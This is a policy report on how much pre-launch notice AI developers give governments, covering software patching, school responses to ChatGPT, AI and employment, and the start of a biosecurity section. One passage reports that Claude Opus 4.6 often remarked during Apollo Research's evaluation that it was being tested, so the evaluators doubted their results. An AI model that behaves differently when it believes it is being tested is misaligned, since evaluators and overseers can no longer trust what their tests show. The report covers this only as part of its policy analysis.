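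| Median gap between a leading lab's releases in 2026 | 49 days | R&D World |

Governments got these testing periods under voluntary arrangements. Anthropic could have given more notice, since its own staff had the models for longer. The longest access period miclchen found for a recent model was the four weeks OpenAI gave the evaluation group METR before launching GPT-5 in August 2025.

The 49-day figure affects how useful notice can be, although it is not a lead time. If four companies each launched a model every 49 days and gave 30 days' notice each time, officials would have two or three notices open at any moment, compared with fewer than one at the 2023 pace. A small team might still be assessing one model when the next two notices arrived.

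### How long responses take

Response times range from weeks to years.

| Measure | Case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Software patches | Mozilla fixes 271 flaws in its Firefox browser using Mythos Preview | about a month |
| Executive order | From the Mythos Preview announcement to Executive Order 14409 | 56 days |
| School guidance | From ChatGPT's launch to the Department for Education's statement for England on 29 March 2023 | 119 days |
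| Training programme | From the UK government's announcement of free college courses for adults in England (September 2020) to their start (April 2021) | about 6 months |
| Regulation | From the US Federal Trade Commission's first formal notice of a rule against impersonating businesses and government (December 2021) to the rule taking effect (April 2024) | about 27 months |
| Statute | From the European Commission's proposal of the AI Act (April 2021) to its entry into force (August 2024) | about 39 months |

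These times are rough guides, because they are measured from different starting points and few of the institutions were working as fast as they could. The Department for Education's 119 days probably include weeks when nobody there considered ChatGPT urgent. Several of the measured periods also end before anyone is protected. An executive order only directs agencies to begin work, a college course takes months to complete, and most of the AI Act's duties took effect later than the Act itself.

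After a developer writes a patch, it still has to reach users. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working attacks, for about $1,000 each. Publishing a fix can therefore expose users who don't yet have it. Mozilla's month is best understood as the time to repair the code, and a hospital that tests every update before installing it will need longer.

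Governments can respond much faster when they can use existing powers. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in a fake version of President Biden's voice. Eighteen days later, the US Federal Communications Commission announced that a 1991 law on automated calls already covered AI-generated voices. Work on earlier bills can also save time. California took about nine months to pass SB 53 in 2025, but legislators had already been through many of the arguments over a broader bill that the governor vetoed the year before.

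Clymer and colleagues state that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation, but they don't give separate figures for each practice. Their recommendations came from a two-day workshop with 20 participants and are mainly for developers.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) lists 65 things a government might need to do in an AI crisis, such as containing a dangerous model, and rates some of them against a set of scenarios. In the vast majority of cases, the team judged that the government could not act within the scenario's timescale unless it had prepared beforehand. The ratings were somewhat better for cyber and biological crises because existing institutions could handle part of the work. The team rated only 13 of the 65, each at most twice, and calls the results preliminary. The results are still consistent with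 the gap between the 18 days a ruling took under an old law and the 27 months a new rule took.

### A fast measure and a slow one

A browser maker that needs 30 days to repair a set of flaws would finish 12 days early if the developer gave it 42 days' notice, even if the developer released the model to everyone on launch day. Forty-two days is the most notice Anthropic could have given for Mythos Preview, counting from its first internal use. With eight days' notice and no buffer, the maker would finish 22 days late. If the capability took four months to spread, the maker could start on launch day and still finish about three months early. So for fast measures, notice matters most when the buffer is short.

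If a regulator needs a new rule that takes as long as the Federal Trade Commission's, it needs about 830 days. With 42 days' notice and a seven-month buffer, it would have about 255 days, leaving it about 575 days short. With about 225 days' notice instead of 42, the most OpenAI could have given for GPT-4 if training ended at the start of August, the regulator would still be more than a year short.

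To finish in time with a seven-month buffer, the regulator would need about 617 days' notice before launch. A lab that launches a model every 49 days would release about a dozen other models in that period, and would have to describe a model it had not yet designed.

### Early notice or specific notice

The calculations so far assume that the notice contains something useful from the first day, but an earlier notice is likely to be vaguer. During the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw early signs that the model would be very capable in general. Its ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers emerged in testing. In early February, the company might truthfully have told a cybersecurity agency to expect a strong model. It could not have mentioned browsers until after the tests, so that warning would probably have come less than 42 days before the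 announcement.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish a model's performance, such as how accurately it predicts the next word, from its capabilities, such as solving a programming problem. Performance improves smoothly as developers add computation, but capabilities may appear abruptly and are harder to predict. A developer can therefore forecast that its next model will predict text better, but may not know which new tasks the model will be able to do.

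Later stages of development can also add capabilities. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and all the improvement came from post-training. The company described the new model's cyber capabilities as "emergent". An official who knew everything about the base model could still have missed them. Some abilities become known only after launch. Epoch AI published its Firefox result about eleven weeks after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

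More testing produces a more specific warning but leaves less time before launch. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before launch. The model often remarked that it was being tested, so Apollo doubted that the tests would show how it normally behaves. Apollo decided that better experiments would take too long and gave no formal assessment. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks, according to miclchen. If a company gives testers access four weeks before launch and they use all 20 business days, their findings arrive on launch day.

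A developer could instead send an early general notice and a specific one later, but officials might guess wrongly at the details missing from the first. Mengesha and colleagues cite the UK's pandemic planning as an example. Influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

They recommend that governments begin with measures that would help in many scenarios, such as deciding who will lead a response and which legal powers they can use. A general notice would be enough to start that work. If the regulator in the slow example used the time to draft a rule or find an existing law that applied, it might need weeks instead of years to respond once the specific warning came.

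## Education: what schools could have done with earlier notice

OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months into the American school year, and school officials had to decide within weeks whether to block it, allow it or wait.

### Blocks, reversals and the first guidance

Los Angeles, the second-largest school district in the United States, blocked ChatGPT in December 2022. The district wanted to "protect academic honesty" while it assessed the risks and benefits, according to Chalkbeat's *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT*. New York City, the largest district, followed in January 2023, about five weeks after ChatGPT's launch. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland also banned it (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Chicago and Philadelphia did not. A spokesperson for Jefferson County, Kentucky, told Chalkbeat that nobody there had raised concerns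 about the chatbot.

New York City's school ban on ChatGPT was partial. The schools chancellor, David Banks, explained in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard* that ChatGPT had joined YouTube, Netflix and Roblox on a list of restricted sites, and that any school could ask for access. ABC News noted in *New York City school officials block access to controversial artificial intelligence ChatGPT* that pupils could also use it at home or on their own phones. Banks reversed the policy in May 2023, writing that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked the technology's potential. By then his staff had talked to technology companies and to teachers who were already using chatbots in class. The staff could have talked to the companies before the launch, but the teachers had learned from a product that was already public. That October the city announced an AI Policy Lab to guide its approach (Klein, 2023,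 *180 Degree Turn*).

Guidance took longer to arrive than blocks on ChatGPT. The International Baccalaureate, which sets exams for schools in many countries, announced in February 2023 that pupils could quote ChatGPT if they credited it. England's Department for Education published a statement at the end of March, and the body that represents Britain's main exam boards issued rules on AI in coursework that spring. *What the Head of ChatGPT Told Congress About AI's Potential* (Klein, 2023) reports that US senators questioned OpenAI's Sam Altman on 16 May but avoided the subject of pupils' cheating.

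UNESCO, the UN's education agency, met online with more than 40 ministers on 25 May 2023 to discuss chatbots in education, according to UN News' *UNESCO unveils new AI roadmap for classrooms* (2023). A UNESCO text on the GCED Clearinghouse site describes governments worldwide as still working out their responses. UNESCO had also surveyed more than 450 schools and universities and found that fewer than 10 per cent had a policy or formal guidance on generative AI. The respondents belonged to UNESCO's own networks, according to DJS Research's *Less than 10% of educational institutions have formal guidance on generative AI* (2023), so the figure may not hold for schools in general. UNESCO published 48 pages of guidance on 7 September 2023, GovTech reported, more than nine months after ChatGPT's launch.

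### OpenAI's text classifier

Many institutions hoped that software could identify essays written by a chatbot. On 31 January 2023 OpenAI released a free classifier for this purpose, a language model trained on pairs of texts about the same topic, one written by a person and one by an AI model.

On a "challenge set" of English texts, OpenAI's classifier labelled 26 per cent of the AI-written passages and 9 per cent of the human-written ones as likely AI-written, according to the company's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). If chatbots had written 20 essays in a batch of 100, the classifier would have flagged about five of the 20 and about seven of the other 80 at those rates, so most of the pupils under suspicion would have been innocent. It might have made fewer errors on ordinary essays, but OpenAI warned that it was very unreliable on texts shorter than 1,000 characters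 and that pupils could edit a text to evade it. The company withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

Earlier notice to governments would not have given schools a reliable detector of AI-written text. OpenAI had built the models, had unlimited access to their output and had already released a detector, but it still could not make a reliable one. A ministry would have been in a worse position to build one. Better commercial detectors appeared later, after more research, but schools needed one in December 2022.

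A ministry that had seen early test results could still have usefully advised schools not to rely on AI-text detectors. Many universities adopted them. The software company Turnitin announced that customers had used its detector on 65 million essays in three months, according to Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023).

### What three, six and twelve months would have allowed

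ChatGPT had no adaptation buffer, so schools would have had only the notice period in which to carry out any measure. Three months' notice would have reached officials at the end of August 2022, as American schools were reopening. Six months' notice would have come at the end of May, but the summer holiday would have taken up much of that time. Twelve months' notice would have come before OpenAI released InstructGPT, when the company could hardly have described a chatbot built on later models.

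The three response times below are rough estimates, based where possible on how long schools and researchers took after ChatGPT's launch. All three are far longer than ChatGPT's thirteen days, though GPT-4's seven months would have covered the first two.

| Measure | Estimated response time | 3 months' notice | 6 months' notice | 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block on school networks | about a month | enough | enough | enough |
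| Short briefing for teachers | 2 to 4 months | borderline | enough | enough |
| Baseline survey of pupils' work | 3 to 6 months | borderline | enough | enough |
| AI tutor for schools, as a pilot | 6 months or more | too short | borderline | enough |
| Randomised trial, with a draft of the results | 10 to 12 months | too short | too short | borderline |
| Training for most teachers | more than 2 years | too short | too short | too short |
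| New rules for a two-year exam course | more than 2 years | too short | too short | too short |

Schools didn't need earlier notice to block ChatGPT, and Los Angeles did so within a month of its launch. Teachers also didn't need it to make the simplest change to assessment, which was to have pupils write essays by hand in class. Public exams are much slower to change. Pupils in England who began a two-year A-level course in September 2022 sat their exams in summer 2024, and an exam board can't easily change how much coursework counts once a course has begun.

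Teacher briefings are a better case for notice. A few pages could have explained what a chatbot could write, where it made mistakes and how to set work that was harder to hand over to it. OpenAI had a preliminary guide for educators ready by the end of January 2023, two months after the launch. But a ministry that had promised to keep an unreleased product secret could not have briefed hundreds of thousands of teachers about it. It could have briefed them on GPT-3 without any notice from OpenAI.

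The time needed to build a school chatbot with limits that teachers set depends heavily on who builds it. Khan Academy, a non-profit that provides free online lessons, got early access to GPT-4 in 2022 and announced a tutor built on it the day the model launched in March 2023. It had experienced software developers and began with a limited pilot. Los Angeles launched its own AI platform for pupils, called Ed, in March 2024, almost sixteen months after ChatGPT's release. The platform later failed, according to *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026). Advance access helped Khan Academy, which could already build such a tool, but there is little reason to think it would have done the same for an average school district.

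Baseline studies are the only measure on the list that schools could not have done equally well after the launch. To find out how a chatbot changes pupils' writing or study habits, researchers need to know what those habits and writing were like beforehand. With three months' notice, they might have added questions to surveys already planned for that autumn, and with six months' they could have collected samples of homework. Old exam scripts provide part of the missing record, but they don't show how pupils worked at home. A baseline would have improved later decisions, though it would not have protected anyone in the winter of 2022. In 2026 New York officials still admitted that they had little hard data on how much AI their schools were using, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026).

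### A trial of AI tutors

The best-known experiment on chatbots and learning suggests what governments could have learned from a trial before launch. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two GPT-4 tutors at a large secondary school in Turkey. In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 pupils from about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already covered, pupils worked through practice problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam with very similar problems.

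Only the practice period differed between classes. The school already placed most pupils in classes at random, and the researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions. Pupils in the control classes had their notes and textbook. A second group also had "GPT Base", a chat window much like ChatGPT. The third had "GPT Tutor", which used the same window but had hidden instructions to give hints and not the answer. Those instructions also contained the correct solution and pupils' common mistakes.

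Compared with the control classes, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent and GPT Tutor by 127 per cent. In the exam, pupils who had practised with GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower than the control classes, while those who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as the control classes. The percentages are large partly because the problems were hard. In the working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the control classes averaged about 32 marks out of 100 in the exam, and pupils who had used GPT Base scored about five marks lower.

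Pupils most often asked GPT Base for the answer. When the researchers did the same ten times for each problem, it was right only 51 per cent of the time. But these errors did not seem to explain the exam results. Bastani and colleagues think it more likely that pupils used the chatbot as a "crutch" and so missed the practice they needed. Pupils with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and pupils with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had. A school that relied on homework marks and pupils' own opinions could therefore have concluded that GPT Base was helping.

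That finding would have helped a ministry in 2022, but it would probably have come too late. The researchers ran their sessions in autumn 2023 and dated their first draft July 2024. If another team had started in September 2022, just after OpenAI finished training GPT-4, and worked at the same pace, its draft would have appeared in July 2023. By then GPT-4 had been public for four months and New York had lifted its block. A faster team could have reported the exam scores by January 2023, which was before GPT-4's release but after ChatGPT's.

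It is also unclear what officials would have done with the result. The Turkish trial favours tutors with safeguards over plain chatbots, but a school can't choose which chatbot a pupil uses at home. It was also one experiment in one school, with exams straight after practice, and other trials have had different results. In *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor in Schools Can Improve Learning Outcomes* (2024), researchers replaced ordinary English homework with GPT-4 sessions in a randomised trial with four secondary-school classes, and learning improved. Later work is closer to the Turkish result. According to FutureEd, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper on maths students, adds to the evidence that AI leads students to skip the thinking they learn from.

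New York's later decisions suggest that research alone would not have settled the matter. The Turkish results had been public for more than a year and a half when the city proposed guidelines in March 2026 that left most pupils' use of AI to individual teachers. It dropped them only after a backlash from parents, who may have heard about the research, and adopted much stricter rules in September.

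### How far schools had adapted by 2026

Schools have had four years to respond to ChatGPT since its launch, far longer than any developer could have given them beforehand. Progress in the first year was slow. In autumn 2023, 18 per cent of American teachers were using AI for teaching, according to RAND's *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms*. CSBA's *Teachers slow to embrace AI* reported from the same research that only 5 per cent of school districts had a policy on pupils' use of AI and another 31 per cent were developing one.

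Schools' use of AI then grew faster than their preparation for it. RAND figures in eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?* (2026) show that by 2025, 54 per cent of students and 53 per cent of teachers in core subjects used AI for school. Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025) noted that two states had recently begun to require schools to write their own AI policies. GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) reported a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, which found that 85 per cent of teachers had used AI in the 2024–25 school year, but only about half had received any training or information about it from their school. Brenan's *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (2026) gave a Gallup figure of 59 per cent of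 educators for the following year. Use is unlikely to have fallen that far, so the two surveys probably counted different things, and their figures don't form a trend.

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 found that four in five American secondary-school and college students used AI for schoolwork, while only half of middle and high schools had any policy on it. Only 6 per cent of teachers in schools with a policy called it clear, and 47 per cent of students had wanted to use AI for a task but didn't know whether they were allowed to (Constantin, 2026, *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear*). In another 2026 survey, 43 per cent of teachers had received no AI training, and fewer than a quarter felt adequately trained to help pupils use it (Rubin, *Survey*). A teachers' union and AI developers have formed a partnership to train 400,000 teachers, but it held its first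 session only in March 2026 (Vilcarino, 2026, *Educators Feel Confident They Can Teach About AI. What Do Parents Think?*).

In September 2026 the two largest districts brought back restrictions. New York banned pupils up to eighth grade from using generative AI for a year, which affects about 600,000 children (Gould, 2026, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*). It announced the policy eight days before the start of school and had not published which 38 programs would have their AI features disabled. On the same day Los Angeles barred all its pupils, an estimated 378,000, from using generative AI on district devices for a year. The decision surprised some of its own officials, Mills Rodrigo reported. Both districts plan to use the year to work out a longer-term policy. The new rules partly reflect a change in what parents want, so they are not simply evidence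 of poor preparation, but a secret launch does not explain why they came so late.

Differences between rich and poor districts are stronger evidence that schools lacked capacity. Every district could learn about ChatGPT on the same day, so unequal notice can't explain the gaps in the support they provided. A RAND survey found that 67 per cent of low-poverty districts had given teachers AI training, compared with 39 per cent of high-poverty districts (Education Week, 2025). In an earlier RAND survey, 25 per cent of principals in the lowest-poverty schools said their school or district provided guidance on AI, compared with 13 per cent in the highest-poverty schools. Unequal money and staff time can explain these gaps. One person who had interviewed administrators told Education Week (2026) that they feel they "don't have a lot of time to figure it out".

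Six months to prepare before the launch might have been more useful to schools than the six months after it, because since 2022 they have had to write rules for products that pupils already use and that change every few months. But schools would have had much less reason to act before the launch. If only one district in twenty had a policy for pupils after a year of constant publicity, few would have written one because of a confidential letter about a product they had never seen. The districts most likely to act on such a letter were those with staff to spare, so notice without extra money would probably have widened the gap between rich and poor schools.

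## Employment: what earlier notice could and could not change

A pupil could hand in an essay written by ChatGPT on the day OpenAI launched it. But a chatbot that can do part of a bookkeeper's work does not affect her job until her employer buys it, connects it to the firm's accounts and decides that the office needs fewer people. The employer may never decide this. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) note in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that higher productivity can raise or lower employment in an occupation, depending partly on how much more of the work customers buy when it becomes cheaper.

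ChatGPT had no adaptation buffer in the strict sense, but for employment the relevant delay lasts until firms have changed how they work, which can take years. In autumn 2023, about ten months after the launch, fewer than 4 per cent of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. Individual workers adopted AI faster. Nearly half of American workers used it by 2025, according to surveys that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, but a worker can use a free chatbot even if their firm has not reorganised.

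Employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts between January and November 2026, compared with 54,694 by the same point in 2025, according to a count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray and Christmas reported in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). The 2026 figure was 21 per cent of all the cuts it counted. Employers citing AI in November included insurers and makers of consumer products as well as technology companies. These are the employers' own explanations, and citing AI may please investors more than citing weak sales. Even so, the increase came in the fourth year after ChatGPT's launch.

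### The exposure study published with GPT-4

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Three days later, Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and Pamela Mishkin, who worked with OpenAI, and Daniel Rock, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, posted a paper on the labour market, *GPTs are GPTs*. The second "GPTs" stands for general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine.

The team started from a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Human raters, and separately GPT-4 itself, judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. If the model could do this alone, the task was directly exposed. If it would first need extra software, such as a link to a firm's records, the team's middle measure, β, gave the task half weight:

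β = share of tasks directly exposed + ½ × share exposed with extra software

If an occupation has 20 equally important tasks, of which four are directly exposed and eight need extra software, its β is 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4. The team estimated that about 80 per cent of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19 per cent at least half.

The study was useful as a warning to a labour ministry because it covered particular occupations, used the government's own categories and was free to read. But the researchers declined to predict when firms would adopt the technology, and a high score meant only that a task could take less time. Officials could not tell from the score whether employers would cut jobs, create them or give the same people different work.

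Economists made the most visible use of the scores. Three years later, Brynjolfsson and colleagues still used the scores that GPT-4 had produced as one of their two main measures of exposure. Labour ministries that changed a programme because of the scores are harder to find. When the UK's Department for Education published a study of AI and jobs in November 2023, it used an index that academic economists had developed separately. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so it could perhaps have sent the scores to ministries several months earlier. But a confidential draft would probably have made little difference to ministries that made little use of the free public study.

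Anthropic has since published another kind of evidence, the Anthropic Economic Index, which records the tasks people bring to its model Claude and separates requests in which Claude does the work from those in which it helps a person do it. These data are closer to what a labour ministry needs to know, but no developer can include them in a notice before launch, because they come from customers' use of the model.

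### What has happened to young workers

The Stanford team used the exposure scores to look for effects in payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for firms with more than 26 million American workers. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. The team divided occupations into five groups by exposure and tracked employment in each group by age.

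Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed groups at the start, there were about 89 at the end. There would have been 110 if they had kept pace with the other groups, so the shortfall was 19 per cent. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4 per cent.

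The gap came from firms hiring fewer young workers, not from layoffs. Young workers left or lost their jobs less often than before, and this rate fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. The decline in employment was concentrated in occupations where people mostly ask Claude to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly used it as an assistant.

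The gap has grown, but more slowly than the study's headline figures might suggest. Earlier versions reported declines of 13 and then 16 per cent, using a statistical model that adjusted for changes affecting each firm as a whole. The August 2026 version based its headline figure on the simpler comparison instead, which showed a shortfall of 15 per cent in July 2025 and 19 per cent in June 2026.

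Economists disagree about how much of this AI has caused. Employment in more and less exposed occupations was already diverging before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge and several other teams have found. Differences in education make AI's effect even harder to isolate. In a version of the analysis that goes back to 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When the team controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to about 9 points, with a standard error of about 5, so the remaining gap could be due to chance. A poor market for new graduates might therefore explain much of the pattern. But if AI is best at the written-down knowledge that colleges teach, it may affect young workers because their education overlaps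 with what it can do, and controlling for education would hide part of AI's effect.

The sample also raises doubt, because the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the new version, the Stanford team adds that after it improved its data, the estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to how the analysis is set up. Young workers also began to fall behind in early 2023, when very few businesses reported using AI, so AI is unlikely to explain much of the earliest decline.

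Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours through 2024. By contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger that also found less entry into junior roles, and US Census Bureau work that shows similar patterns by age and industry. They add that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which makes expensive borrowing a weaker explanation. AI has probably contributed to the decline in junior hiring, but nobody has established by how much.

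Earlier notice would not have improved the payroll evidence much, because ADP's records already went back to 2018. Economists lack a good record of which firms adopted AI, when, and for what. With one, they could compare firms that adopted AI with similar firms that did not, although firms that choose to adopt may differ in other ways. Statistical agencies could have started collecting this information in 2022 or earlier without advance notice from OpenAI.

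The same dates show that a few months' notice would have helped little with slower measures. If a government had begun drafting a law on the day ChatGPT launched, and taken the 39 months that the EU needed for its AI Act, the law would have been in force by the end of February 2026. If OpenAI had told that government about GPT-4 in August 2022, the law could have been ready around November 2025. By then the shortfall among young workers had already passed 15 per cent. The three extra months would have been useful, but the government could have gained as much time by drafting a little faster.

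### Amodei's warning and the measures that followed

On 28 May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. Governments will rarely get a plainer warning from a developer, and Anthropic saw its own models before anyone else did. But Amodei did not say which occupations would go first or how he had arrived at the figures, and he had a commercial interest in people believing that his products were powerful.

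Amodei's figures reached Congress. Later that year, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make employers report layoffs related to AI. According to Giella, Hawley said when they introduced it that experts projected unemployment of "10-20 percent in the next five years". He gave the same range as Amodei but did not name him.

Other measures had less to do with the warning. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the Labor Department to set up a research hub on AI and jobs, and to use existing discretionary money to retrain displaced workers. President Trump had ordered the plan in January, four months before Amodei spoke. New York also changed its layoff-notice form before the warning. The sponsor's memo for a later New York reporting bill, reproduced in Smith Moses' *Businesses Must Report AI Hiring*, cites nearly 55,000 layoffs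 that companies attributed to AI in 2025, but not Amodei's forecast.

| Measure | What it provides | Latest known status, to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York's layoff-notice form | A question about whether automation contributed to the layoffs | In use since March 2025 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (federal) | Reports to the Labor Department on AI-related layoffs by companies and federal agencies | Before Congress; House members introduced their version in June 2026 |
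| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | Disclosure in layoff notices of any connection with AI or other technological change | In force since October 2026 |
| California's SB 951 | A description in layoff notices of the work that AI will take over; quarterly public summaries | Signed on 30 September 2026; takes effect in July 2027 |
| New York's S8706-B | Yearly estimates from employers of jobs lost, gained and left unfilled because of AI | Passed in June 2026; still unsigned in early September |

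California's law is much narrower than an early version of the bill. According to the legislative summaries in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), that version would have required 90 days' notice before AI displaced 25 or more workers, or a quarter of the workforce if that was fewer. An employer that failed to give notice would have owed each worker up to 60 days' back pay. Workers displaced from employers with more than 100 workers would also have had first claim on those employers' other vacancies. Legislators removed all these provisions. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed adds information to notices that employers already had to send. According to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), the law does not change which employers must send them, the 60-day notice period or the penalties.

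Legislators also removed a requirement that employers tell the state when they stop hiring because of AI. That may be the most damaging omission, because the Stanford evidence suggests that young workers lose out mainly through reduced hiring. A firm that stops taking on graduates but dismisses nobody will have nothing to report under SB 951.

New York's S8706-B would partly close this gap. Businesses with more than 50 employees and all publicly traded companies would report how many previously filled positions they have decided not to fill because of AI. The count would still miss a growing firm that once would have created ten junior posts and now creates none. The legislature had passed the bill by July 2026 (National Law Review, *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System*, 2026). In September, lawmakers were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to act on it (*New York lawmakers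 push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation*, 2026).

All five measures in the table collect information. None provides training, income or a job, or triggers such help when the figures get worse. There is a reasonable case for collecting information first. California Assembly staff who analysed SB 951 wrote that policymakers lacked reliable data on when, where and how AI was contributing to layoffs and hiring freezes. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, argue that workforce policy can respond to effects officials observe in the labour market, while safety and security measures should respond to what models can do. Firms take years to adopt AI, so a labour ministry can often wait for evidence when a cybersecurity agency can't.

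Waiting for evidence works only if the evidence arrives in time. California's law takes effect about 25 months after Amodei's interview, and the state's report on AI and hiring is due by January 2028, more than halfway through his five-year period. Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which observable changes will prompt a response. For example, without any help from developers, a state could automatically subsidise apprentices' wages once hiring of people under 25 in exposed occupations had fallen by a set amount.

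### New York's question about automation

New York was the first of these states to ask employers directly. Since March 2025, its form for mass layoff notices has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. The state asks employers who tick it to name the technology.

More than 160 companies filed layoff notices in roughly the first year that New York's form included a checkbox for automation, and none ticked it, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). The companies included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had all discussed adopting AI tools, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026).

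Nationally, employers publicly blamed AI for almost 5 per cent of layoffs in 2025. At that rate, about eight of New York's filers would have ticked the box for AI, but none did. That is surprisingly low, even though the comparison is rough because the national figure counts jobs rather than filers, and a few large companies could account for most of those jobs.

Some employers may have left the box blank because they were unsure what it meant. National Law Review points out that the state added the question without amending the underlying statute, so employers may not know whether they have to answer. The form is also unclear about which technologies count and whether AI must be the only cause or one of several. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Employers also have little to gain from volunteering the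 information, and a public admission might anger staff and legislators.

The answers could also be mostly honest. If AI reduces employment mainly by leaving junior posts unfilled, it will cause few mass layoffs. The answers on New York's form would then look the same whether AI had no effect or had kept thousands of graduates from finding a first job. Officials who relied on the form would learn very little, even though the state had started asking two months before Amodei's warning.

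### Notice of a layoff and notice of a capability

Research on ordinary layoffs gives good reason to think notice can help workers. In *Mandatory Notice of Layoff, Job Search, and Efficiency*, Jonas Cederlöf, Peter Fredriksson, Arash Nekoei and David Seim used Swedish records to measure its effect. Many Swedish workers become entitled to a longer notice period at 55, so the economists could compare otherwise very similar people on either side of that age. Those entitled to longer notice spent less time out of work and found better-paid jobs. The main reason seems to be that people search more successfully while they still have a job.

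A layoff notice works because it gives a particular person a date and a reason to act. An accounts clerk who learns in January that her job will end on 30 June can start applying that week, put off a large purchase and ask about training. If a developer announced instead that its next model could reconcile accounts, she would have to guess whether and when she would lose her job. Her employer might not buy the model for two years, or ever, and if it did, it might keep her to check the model's work. If she left at once, she could give up a secure job for nothing, and if every clerk in the country retrained, most of them might be preparing for a loss that never came.

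Employers are the first to know which jobs they plan to cut, so a duty to warn workers belongs with them. A New York proposal, the "automation displacement protection act", would have given them that duty. National Law Review reported in May 2026 that the bill would require employers with at least 50 full-time staff in the state to warn workers before AI eliminated their jobs or cut total working time by a quarter or more. The notice would describe the tasks to be automated and name the system's supplier. Affected workers would get 90 days of continued work or equivalent pay, or a place on a retraining programme. Such a law could give them some of the benefit that the economists found in Sweden, even if the developer had told the government nothing before launch.

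A layoff notice cannot help a 22-year-old whom an employer never hired. Advance warning would have helped her most at 18, when she chose what to study. That is four years' notice, far more than the 42 days or seven months that developers have held recent models before launch. Only a broad forecast such as Amodei's covers a period that long, and it gives a school-leaver very little help in choosing between accountancy and nursing.

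## Biosecurity: early warnings and what was done with them

Almost two years before he forecast a jump in unemployment, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned the US Senate that AI might help people make biological weapons, and gave a rough timeframe. Officials therefore had years of notice in biosecurity, the prevention of outbreaks that people cause by accident or on purpose. The argument for advance notice assumes that there was a useful measure that required the extra time, and that officials would have taken it. Biosecurity offers a fairly direct test of both assumptions.

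### The testimony of July 2023

*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), prepared for a Senate hearing on 25 July, describes a six-month study that Anthropic ran with biosecurity experts. They asked whether language models could supply the specialised knowledge that someone would need to misuse biology and could not find in textbooks or on Google. The models of the time could supply some of it, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from recent progress, Amodei saw a substantial risk that, without safeguards, models would supply all of it within two to three years.

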